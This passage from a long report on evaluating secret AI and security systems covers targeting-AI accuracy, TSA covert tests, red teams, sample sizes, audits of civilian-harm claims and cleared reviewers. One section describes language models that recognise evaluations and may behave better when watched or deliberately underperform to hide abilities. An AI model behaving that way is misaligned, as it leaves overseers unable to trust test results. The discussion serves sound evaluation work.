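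A range also lets the evaluator change one condition at a time. An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, showed how much conditions matter. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor with a slanted view of one ground-launched missile. It then used data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 percent of the time on the new data, but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data.

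Users could not tell from the program's confidence that its accuracy had collapsed. If every answer carried 90 percent confidence, its Brier score would have been 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always reporting 50 percent confidence. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test could not show which change caused the drop. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test. The result is five years old and does not measure the accuracy of any system in use in 2026.

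More recent public results concern different tasks. In 2025 the Air Force tested software that drafts battle plans. An official said its errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025). As another example, the official said a plan might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The official expected later versions to do better.

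A battle-planning problem has no single correct answer, but an evaluator can still test for a known mistake. For example, the evaluator could write 50 problems in which the weather rules out the obvious weapon, then count how many plans use it anyway. The officers who normally check the plans should take the same test, since the official's remedy was to keep a person checking them.

Testing people and software together can reveal problems that testing either alone would miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a Pentagon research programme on AI for air combat in which test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

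### Covert tests at American airports

In a covert test, the evaluator plants a case in live operations without telling the staff. The best-known recent result comes from Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints at American airports. In 2015 undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the ABC News report *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*.

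The government classified the results, so the public count comes from leaks and anonymous officials. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, gave no figure when he testified to the Senate that September. But in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport.

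ABC described red teams at dozens of airports, while Roth said auditors without any special knowledge or training had tested eight. If Roth is right, the result is worse for the TSA, because the people who got past its checkpoints were not expert smugglers. Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and said the auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole under real-world conditions.

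If the leaked count is right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate over the seventy attempts runs from about 88 to 99 percent, which is enough to show that failure was common. But that rate applies to people who deliberately hid the kinds of items the auditors carried, so it is a poor guide to how often screeners miss a pocketknife that a passenger forgot to unpack.

The TSA already had a much larger programme of its own, with about 6,500 covert tests a year. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat those tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had been running them. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find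 testers whom the screeners would not recognise. One small airport used new hires, National Guard members and staff from other federal agencies as testers.

Running thousands more tests would not have corrected this error, because screeners who recognise a tester will recognise the same person next time. Seventy tests by people the screeners don't know can therefore be better evidence than 6,500 by people they recognise.

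However, outside testers are not always stricter. In 2010 the TSA transferred the marking of its screeners' annual certification tests from a contractor to its own staff. Pass rates fell, and officials said this was because the staff marked less flexibly than the contractor had. An evaluator who compares two sets of results should therefore check that both used the same marking rule.

The TSA's inspection office redesigned its covert tests in 2016. GAO (2019) describes several precautions that would also suit tests of a secret AI system:

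- The office chooses airports at random from different regions and size groups, and testers may not return to the same airport within a set period.
- Headquarters staff build the test items and hide them in the same way each time, so that results from different airports are comparable.
- Each tester has a detailed story to explain the trip.
- The office tells the airport's security director only immediately before the test begins.
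- Testers try several checkpoints at the same moment and then leave, because word spreads once the first group of screeners finds out.

For safety, somebody still has to know about the test. If an evaluator fires a gun to test a gunshot detector, for example, one person in the police control room needs to be able to stop armed officers from rushing to the scene. That person should have no part in recording the result.

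### Known cases in the ordinary workload

Covert testers can present only a few cases a day. It is cheaper to slip cases with known answers into the work that staff or software already handle. The TSA does this with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns, explosives and other threats to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The screener should spot the threat and call for a search. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a target must take more training.

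This design can estimate recall with much less work than a review of unflagged cases. In the invented screening system from the last section, reviewers had to read 2,000 unflagged files to find 10 missed members. If the evaluator instead inserts 200 realistic files of known members and the system flags 150, the estimated recall is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 81 percent. The estimate applies only if the inserted members resemble the real ones. Files built from members the agency has already caught will probably be easier to find than those of members it has never noticed.

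A test case checks only the steps that come after the point where the evaluator inserts it. Projected threat images test whether a screener can recognise a picture of a bomb, but not whether the X-ray machine would have produced a clear picture of a real one. Similarly, adding a fake alert to an analyst's queue tests only the analyst. To test the software as well, the evaluator has to add the case to the raw images or reports the software receives.

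Inserted cases can change the performance they are meant to measure. The TSA uses projected images partly to keep screeners attentive, so a screener who sees several fake guns in a shift may be more alert than one who sees none. A good score with the images on may therefore not show how well screeners perform with them off. The TSA switched the images off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because the machines' software was incompatible with the projection system.

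GAO also found that nearly 14 percent of airports submitted no projection results in 2013. Some older machines could not send results automatically, and the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national trends.

A trend can mislead even when no results are missing. If nearly all screeners catch an image, the TSA may replace it with a harder one, which is sensible for training. But if screeners improve while the images get harder, their average score may not change. To measure change, an evaluator should keep a fixed set of cases, show each one rarely, and use different cases for training.

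A fake target in a live military system could lead to a real attack. Before inserting one, the evaluator should test that a separate safeguard will block any strike on it. If the operator cannot guarantee this, the evaluator should use a copy of the system that has no connection to weapons or to the people who order strikes.

### Red teams

A red team looks for whatever makes a system fail and uses each attempt to improve the next, while the other designs count how often the system fails on cases chosen in advance. Suppose a team tries 400 ways of covering a launcher and finds 12 that hide it from the software. That 3 percent is not the system's failure rate, because the team chose what to try and would have dropped approaches that did nothing and kept adjusting the promising ones. A more skilled team might have found 50.

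The 12 successes establish that the failure exists. To estimate how often it occurs in practice, the evaluator also needs to know how common these covers are and how often the software misses a covered launcher. If 5 percent of launchers in a random field sample have one of the covers, and the software misses 80 percent of covered launchers in repeated trials, then the covers cause it to miss about 4 percent of all launchers.

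That number could change quickly. If the enemy learns of the weakness and covers every launcher, the software will miss 80 percent of them. So a failure that a red team finds can matter a great deal even if it is rare in existing data.

Operators often object that a red team had more time or inside knowledge than any enemy would. Sometimes they are right, so the evaluator should record how many hours the team spent, what skills it had and what it knew about the system. A failure that took six months and a copy of the source code to find is less urgent than one found in an afternoon with everyday materials. The evaluator should keep the same record when the team finds nothing, because a brief search by people with little access is weak evidence that the system is sound.

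Results from different red teams are hard to compare. GAO notes that the TSA might run the same number of red-team tests at two airports but use entirely different types of test. The inspection office's later design, with standard scenarios and random selection, was better suited to measuring performance across the country, but it gave testers less freedom than a red team usually has.

Operators may also leave a failure unfixed after a test finds it. Defense Daily quotes GAO's finding that since 2015 the inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities from its covert tests, and that the TSA's process for handling them had formally resolved none by September 2018. An evaluator should ask for the list of earlier failures and repeat the attacks that exposed the ones the operator says it has fixed.

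### How many tests are enough

The number of tests depends on how rare a failure the evaluator needs to rule out. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is:

*chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ*

A system that fails 1 percent of the time has a 4.9 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So after 300 straight passes, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of tests passed without a failure gives approximately this upper limit.

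| Tests, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 tests raises the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent. To allow for one failure and still rule out a 1 percent rate, an evaluator needs about 470 tests. The number of tests should be fixed beforehand, because an operator who can stop whenever the results look good will tend to stop after a lucky run.

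A 1 percent failure rate may be acceptable for a system that a person uses twice a day, but it means 50 failures a day for one that handles 5,000 cases in that time.

The limit also applies only to the kind of case tested. In one scenario from 2016, the TSA's inspection office ran 280 tests at larger airports of whether certain assembled explosive devices could get through in carry-on bags. The results are classified. Even if screeners had caught all 280, a miss rate of about 1.1 percent would still have been plausible for those devices, and the tests would not have measured how often screeners miss explosives hidden under clothing.

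Tests that resemble one another provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 test images by cropping and rotating 10 photographs, so that each photograph supplies 30. The number of independent tests they are worth is roughly:

*effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

In this formula, *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number in each group, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. If *r* is 0.2, the 300 images are equivalent to about 44 independent tests, and a system that passed all of them could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 6.6 percent. If the images from each photograph always pass or fail together, the 300 images are equivalent to only 10 tests, and the upper limit rises to 26 percent.

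Someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable, because no formula gives the answer. A National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing concluded that users or operators have as much say as developers and testers in how much testing is necessary. Users know how much harm a failure would do them. But an operator in a hurry has a reason to accept less testing, so the evaluator should get the tolerable rate in writing before the first test.

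### How a passed test becomes misleading

Test cases can leave out the most likely threats. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios that used the faster PreCheck lanes, where approved passengers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. Of the 30 scenarios that the TSA's operations staff tested the following year, only one used such a lane. The staff said they relied mainly on professional judgment and wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. Choosing scenarios this way is reasonable for checking whether screeners follow the rules, but a high score would not have shown that the airport could stop the attacks the TSA expected.

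Operators also get better at the test without getting better at the job. In 2015 the TSA let screeners take up to two practice runs before an examiner scored them on practical skills, and it split the annual test into quarterly parts. Pass rates rose. Practising a task just before the test would raise scores even if officials were right that the old format had made screeners anxious. The problem can be worse with software, because a developer who obtains the test images can train the program on them until it gets every one right. The evaluator should keep some cases that the operator never sees and retire any that leak.

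Adversaries adapt too, as North Vietnamese troops did when they learned to fool the sensors in Laos. A range test with last year's decoys measures performance only against the tactics the enemy used then. The evaluator should ask people who study the adversary for new decoys and run the old and new sets side by side. If the system handles only the old ones, its earlier pass is no longer evidence that it works against the current threat.

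An update can make a test result obsolete. When contractors retrained Maven's models during the war in Ukraine, they may have fixed the errors with snow and tanks while introducing others. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no consensus on how often to retest AI after deployment. A fixed interval is a poor rule because a system might change five times in one quarter and not at all in the next. It is safer to run a short standard test after every change to the model, its instructions or its sensors, and to repeat the full test when the short one shows a drop or the change is large. Each result should include the version number of the software that produced it.

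### AI models that recognise tests

Just as screeners sometimes recognise a tester's face, recent language models can often detect a test from its wording or setting, and this may change how they behave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, 96 percent of runs showed the model considering whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

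This figure alone does not establish that the model can tell a test from real work, because it might wonder about tests just as often while helping ordinary users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly by showing 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts and asking them to identify the tests. Given one transcript of each kind, a model's scores would correctly pick out the test between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

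A model that recognises a test can bias the result in either direction. As Li and colleagues point out, it may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform to hide an ability.

The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure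 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's disclosures leave it unclear how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests and give little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour.

The strength of a passed test as evidence depends on how recognising the test changes a system's behaviour. In the earlier example, 90 percent of working systems and 20 percent of failing ones pass, and the system has an even chance of working before the test. Suppose that failing systems recognise the test 96 percent of the time.

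| What recognition does to a failing system | Share of failing systems that pass | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 82% |
| Makes it behave like a working system one time in ten | 27% | 77% |
| Always makes it behave like a working system | 87% | 51% |

In the last row, a pass is almost worthless, but a failure would still be informative unless the model failed because it thought the scenario was fictional and harmless.

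A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning will not always reveal the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, and partly succeeded for all six. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that they act on the difference.

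An evaluator can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real records and inserting them into the system's normal workload. Before using the tests, the evaluator can mix them with real cases and ask the same model, in separate sessions, to pick them out. If it does so easily, the tests need more work. If it cannot, that is encouraging but not conclusive, since the model may answer dishonestly or the question may be badly worded. The evaluator should also run matched cases with and without obvious signs of a test and compare what the model does. If its behaviour differs greatly, its test scores are not reliable evidence of how it behaves in use, and the evaluator will have to rely more on random samples of its real work.

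## Auditing from outside with evidence the operator does not control

Random samples and planted cases both need the operator's cooperation. The seventh step is an adversarial audit, a review by people whose task is to disprove the operator's claims. Outsiders can carry one out even if the operator refuses to cooperate, using evidence it does not control, such as bomb craters, satellite photographs, survivors' accounts, and documents that a court may order it to release.

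### The procedure

1. **Fix the claim.** In written testimony to the House in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Iran war was validating the department's approach "in real time". The evidence included a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. No crater could disprove a usage figure. "Fewer than one strike in 100 killed a civilian" is a claim that evidence can disprove.
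2. **Choose incidents by a rule set in advance.** "Every strike in these three towns between January and March" is a rule. "The strikes we heard about" is not.
3. **Gather several kinds of evidence, and note who controlled each.** Satellite images can date a wall but seldom show who was inside a building. Witnesses can say who was inside but may fear the local authorities. Somebody chose which files to leak, and the operator chose what to black out in the files it released.
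4. **Mark each incident on separate questions.** Did the event happen, who caused it, and does it contradict the claim? Allow "unresolved" as an answer to each.
5. **Invite the operator to rebut.** Send coordinates, times and a deadline, and ask for records as well as a verdict.
6. **Publish every incident chosen,** including those where the operator was right.

Coordinates matter because an operator can search its log in the wrong place. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, has a file on a reported strike in Iraq that killed 22 civilians. The American-led coalition had announced six strikes "near Al Qaim" for the same two days but later rejected the report because none of its strikes matched the area. Both statements could be true, since "near" can cover many miles and Iraqi government forces were also suspected of the strike. In another case near Al Qaim, from February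 2016, the coalition conceded three deaths, compared with nine in a local report. Three years later it gave Airwars the location to within a 100-metre box, precise enough to compare with a particular house.

### Iraq: every strike site in three places

The best-known audit of this kind is *The Uncounted* (2017), by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal in the New York Times Magazine. They picked three areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State had held (a small town, a larger one and a crowded district of Mosul) and went to every air strike site they could identify there, 103 in all, whether or not anyone had complained about the strike. About one in five of the coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which was roughly one in 150.

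Unlike a list of strikes known to have killed civilians, the survey included strikes that killed none, so it could produce a rate. If the 103 sites are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 29 percent, so chance does not explain the gap with the official rate. The choice of places may explain part of it, because the official rate covered all of Iraq, including strikes on open country, while the three surveyed areas were all built up. But the survey left out western Mosul, which saw some of the war's heaviest bombing. Residents may also have been wrong, or afraid to be frank, about whether a dead neighbour was a fighter.

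Two months before the survey appeared, the coalition's commander, General Stephen Townsend, argued that outside reports of civilian deaths were vastly inflated. His complaint is reasonable when applied to tallies built from unchecked media reports, but much weaker against findings from people who went to the sites.

In December 2021 the New York Times began publishing the military's side of the comparison, more than 1,300 confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths obtained through records requests and lawsuits. Khan visited many of the sites and compared what she found with the files. The military's reviewers had rarely visited a site or spoken to a survivor, so "no evidence of civilian deaths" often meant that nobody had looked on the ground. Central Command replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that it tries to learn from them. In 2022 the Pentagon released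 a plan to reduce civilian casualties. The files are a poor basis for an error rate because they cover only strikes where someone had reported civilian deaths.

### The Baghdadi raid

A single released file can be enough to test a claim about a single strike. After the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the military said that the van its aircraft had destroyed carried enemy combatants who ignored warning shots. NPR sued for the military's 2020 report on the strike and received a redacted copy. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) compares the claims with the military's own records:

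| Official claim | What the records say |
|---|---|
| The van fired on helicopters ("initial reports") | A 2020 email says there was no shooting from the van |
| A second explosion indicated weapons on board | The report could not conclude what the explosion was |
| The men ignored warning shots | The shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the moving van |
| The men were combatants | No evidence beyond the troops' assessment that night |

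The third row relies only on arithmetic, so it holds even if the survivor, Barakat, is wrong about everything else. At 15 miles an hour a van covers 6.7 metres a second, so the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At 30 miles an hour, he would have had half that time.

The analyst who wrote the report's summary had recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the dead and injured counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported that conclusion. Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of anyone producing one. It also said it had ordered no formal investigation because it "deemed the civilian casualty allegations not credible". The reviewers had doubted that NPR's sources were truthful, but apparently never contacted Barakat.

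The military has a partial answer in its report, which describes two earlier volleys near the village, meant to keep civilians indoors, although Barakat says the three men saw none. NPR's evidence is also limited, because receipts show that Barakat was hauling olives in the days before the raid but not what was in the van that night, and because he hopes for compensation. NPR showed that the official reasons for calling the men hostile were weak, but did not prove who they were. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, noted that the military's report mostly addresses whether troops acted reasonably on what they knew. Troops could have met that standard and still killed farm workers.

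NPR's article does not mention Maven, whose role in the raid became public three years later. An outside audit can expose a questionable strike and still miss the software that contributed to it.

### Minab: what outsiders have established

The strike on the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 has had far more outside scrutiny, nearly all of it from a distance. Iran requires foreign media to get explicit approval before reporting, and AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) says the agency could not reach the site. Iran also shut down the internet on the first day of the war. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) therefore relied on satellite images, video, human rights reports and people in contact with the families, most of whom feared retribution.

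The evidence is firmest on the building's history. Livingstone reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall appearing between 2013 and 2016 to separate the school from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The Associated Press found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. How many hit the school is still uncertain. Most witnesses describe two, while some reports describe three.

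The death toll shows why auditors should check both sides of a war. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead. In April the local prosecutor reduced this to 156, including a six-month-old fetus, but Iran's footballers still wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup. Airwars (2026) adds names from a government list to its minimum only after an independent source supports them. At one stage it had matched 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names. Its 8 October assessment puts the minimum at 157 people, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

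Accounts differ even on the time of the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at about 10:45 in the morning, while a teacher who survived told Iranian media that the first missile hit at around 11:16. Half an hour makes a large difference when an auditor has to find one strike in a log of hundreds, so the auditor should ask for records covering the whole period instead of picking the more likely time.

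### What the official inquiry has said

The Pentagon has published no findings. The military said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars, but as of June it had not officially admitted causing civilian harm. President Trump said late that month, "I don't think it was us." But in March the New York Times had reported, according to Common Dreams, that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible. An American official later told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

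The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report from July, says the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the available intelligence. A general from outside Central Command ran a separate investigation and submitted findings in April, and Central Command restricted access to the interviews. Anonymous officials gave two explanations for the delay, and both could be true. One said the two reviews could not run at the same time. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the leaked assessment of Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president.

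In October the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

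### Has anyone shown that AI played a role?

Nobody has shown it publicly. The argument has also run together several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Software first picked the building as a target | Allegation only | The dated record of who or what nominated it |
| People listed it years ago and missed the change | Anonymous officials, consistent with the satellite images | The target file and its revisions |
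| Software ranked the target or hurried its review | Maven supported the opening strikes, but no record for this target is public | Logs of what reviewers saw and for how long |
| An AI check would have caught the error | Public listings showed the school | A trial of the check on the whole target list |

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the case against blaming AI. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the compound was a fixed target, of the kind that people choose in advance, and that it probably came from a list built up over decades. This fits the official's account of a forgotten identification. But much of the case is inferred from how the military normally selects such targets. O'Connor cites media reports in which officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance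 on AI. These accounts are compatible if people made the old list and software then helped others work through it too quickly.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search might have found the school. But this argument benefits from hindsight, because we now know which building to search for. To test the claim, someone would have to run the search on every target on the list and count both the protected sites it found and the false alarms. If it wrongly flagged a third of the list, hurried reviewers might start to ignore its warnings.

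More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in March about the use of AI in the strikes. They asked, among other things, whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, citing the investigation. It would probably have said the same whether or not software was involved. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Maven and Claude as "alleged" systems in the case, so the entry is not a finding that either was involved.

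*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a Washington hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and a governance institute. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor source on what Maven did in Minab. Members also put +972 Magazine's Lavender investigation into the record, so an auditor who finds it in a congressional document should not count it as a second source.

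A draft amendment by Ansari (2026), a member of the House, would have asked for something more useful, an unclassified report on any technical errors, false positives and false negatives in the AI systems used, and on whether any system had selected targets without human confirmation.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can see a strike, but not which output prompted it. They also cannot see the wrong target nominations that an analyst rejected, or the attacks never launched because the software detected civilians. In the Minab case, an expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said an AI error was possible but hard to establish, because outsiders do not know what intelligence goes into the system or how it generates targets.

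Even the operator may not know whether AI contributed to a particular strike. Airwars and The Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When asked about AI in specific strikes, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used any (Airwars, 2026). The spokesperson may have meant only that nobody had searched the records. If the statement is literally true, no audit can recover the answer, however much access the auditors get. An evaluator should therefore check, before deployment, that the record of each strike will name the software that contributed to the strike.

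Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Journalists do some of this checking, but they hear mostly about failures. Suppose software supports 1,000 strikes, 50 hit the wrong target, and reporters write about 30 of the wrong strikes and 10 of the correct ones. Three-quarters of the published cases would be failures, although the true error rate is 5 percent.

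Comparing systems by their publicized failures can be just as misleading. If a second system supports 10,000 strikes and 1 percent are wrong, the same press coverage will expose 60 failures. That is twice as many as for the first system, even though the first is five times as likely to be wrong. In both cases reporters miss 40 percent of the failures, so the published count is too low, even though the published share of failures is far too high as an error rate. Known failures still help show how errors happen, but measuring an error rate requires a selection rule like Khan and Gopal's.

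### Two teams and a judge

NPR and Central Command disagreed about the same file, but nobody had the job of deciding between them. A better design has a challenge team that tries to disprove the claim, an operator's team that defends it, and a judge whom neither side can dismiss. It would run like this:

1. Both teams sign the wording of the claim and the standard for disproving it.
2. The judge draws the incidents at random from a list that both sides have checked for gaps.
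3. The challenge team submits its evidence on each incident, and the operator answers with records.
4. Each team gets one reply.
5. The judge marks every incident as correct, wrong or unresolved, and publishes the reasons as far as secrecy allows.

Suppose the judge samples 100 strikes and finds 60 correct, 15 wrong and 25 unresolved because the operator withheld its files. The error rate in the sample is between 15 and 40 percent. If the operator then releases files on 20 of the 25, and they show 16 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones, the range narrows to between 19 and 24 percent. An operator with favorable files therefore gains by releasing them. The judge should not drop the unresolved cases, because an operator can choose to withhold the files that would hurt it most.

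Operators will object that teams paid to find fault will find it everywhere. The judge can discourage weak accusations by publishing how many each team made and how many failed. Adding a few incidents with known answers would test whether the judge can tell a sound accusation from a bad one. A harder problem is that the operator holds nearly all the records. The contest is fair only if the judge can demand documents, and the judge also needs a clearance if those documents are secret.

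### What each level of access allows

Most disputes about Minab concern questions that the available evidence cannot answer, however carefully anyone examines it. The table sets out what each level of access would add:

| Access | What an auditor could conclude about Minab | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Effects: damage, images, witnesses | The building was a school, and who died there | Whether software was involved |
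| Outputs: dated nominations and rankings | Whether software proposed or ranked the building | Whether anyone relied on it |
| Logs: inputs, versions, users' actions | What reviewers saw, how long they took, which warnings they closed | Whether a different input would have changed the result |
| The model, in a working copy | Whether it still nominates the building once the file calls it a school | How people under pressure use its answers |

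An auditor with a separate source of truth can measure error rates from outputs alone, as The Markup did when it matched old predictions with crime reports in Plainfield. To explain a particular error, the auditor needs the logs to tell whether a wrong nomination came from an old database entry, a misread image or a change that a tired officer typed in.

An auditor who has the model can rerun the case, changing one input at a time. The test must use the same model version, instructions and data as on the day, and a language model may need dozens of runs. If the model nominates the building in 48 of 50 runs with the old label and in none with the correct one, the outdated entry was probably enough to produce the nomination. If it still nominates the building in 30 of 50 runs with the correct label, updating the database would not have been a sufficient safeguard.

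Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that model tests reveal little about use in a hurried, hierarchical setting, where people may defer to the machine or lose their own skills. The auditor can study part of this problem with a randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for image analysts, using old target files and the original time limit. If analysts who see the software's recommendation approve many more of the files with a known error than analysts who don't, the recommendation is weakening the human check.

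## Cleared independent evaluators and what makes them independent

Someone has to read the log of nominations to learn whether software proposed the school in Minab as a target, and only people with a security clearance may lawfully read it. The eighth step is to choose who sees the classified material and to settle the terms before they start.

Evaluating a secret system requires a cleared independent evaluator, someone with legal access to the secrets who does not answer to the operator. A clearance means only that the government trusts someone to keep secrets, and the operator's own staff have one too. Officials sometimes answer doubts about a secret system by saying that cleared people have reviewed it, but this does not show that the review was independent.

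Officials who control clearances can also keep reviewers out. In 2006 President George W. Bush refused clearances to Justice Department ethics lawyers who wanted to examine the department's part in warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), so they had to close their inquiry.

### Tests of independence

| Question | Warning sign | Term to get in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator and can dismiss them? | The operator can end the appointment without giving a reason | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated misconduct |
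| Who pays? | The contract comes up for renewal soon after the report is due | A budget for the whole review, set by someone else |
| Who draws the sample? | The operator offers "representative" cases | A random draw by the evaluator from the full, numbered log |
| Who controls the raw data? | Staff bring summaries to a meeting room | Direct access to the original records, and a copy the operator cannot change |
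| Who decides what to publish? | The operator must approve the report | The operator may correct facts and mark secrets, but not edit conclusions |

Few evaluators pass every test of independence, and the most important test depends on the question. For an error rate, the most important things are who picks the sample and whether the evaluator can see the raw data. A contractor paid by the operator may produce a better estimate by drawing a random sample from the full log than an eminent judge would by reading ten files the agency picked. For a verdict that could end a programme, it matters more who can dismiss the evaluator and who can edit the report.

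Dependence can make a passed test much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a pass raised the estimated probability that a system works from 50 to 82 percent. If fear of dismissal leads reviewers to pass 60 percent of systems that don't work, instead of 20 percent, a pass raises that probability only to 60 percent.

### The telephone records review

The best public example of cleared reviewers checking a success claim concerns an NSA surveillance programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The agency collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. Analysts could start from a number they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism and trace its contacts, then the contacts' contacts, up to three steps away.

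After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013, officials defended it and a separate programme under Section 702 of another law by saying that 54 plots had been disrupted. In their list, the intelligence agencies made the weaker claim that one programme or the other had "contributed to a success story" in 54 counterterrorism events. That October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed before a Senate committee that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had some link to the United States.

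Only 12 of the 54 involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined all 12. It asked what investigators had achieved with the records in each case, and whether they could have achieved it by requesting particular suspects' records instead. It then sorted the cases by the kind of help the records gave:

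| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a suspect or plot abroad had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified a previously unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

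The numbers add up to 17 because some cases fell into more than one category. The board judged that the programme had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation of a threat to the United States, as its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

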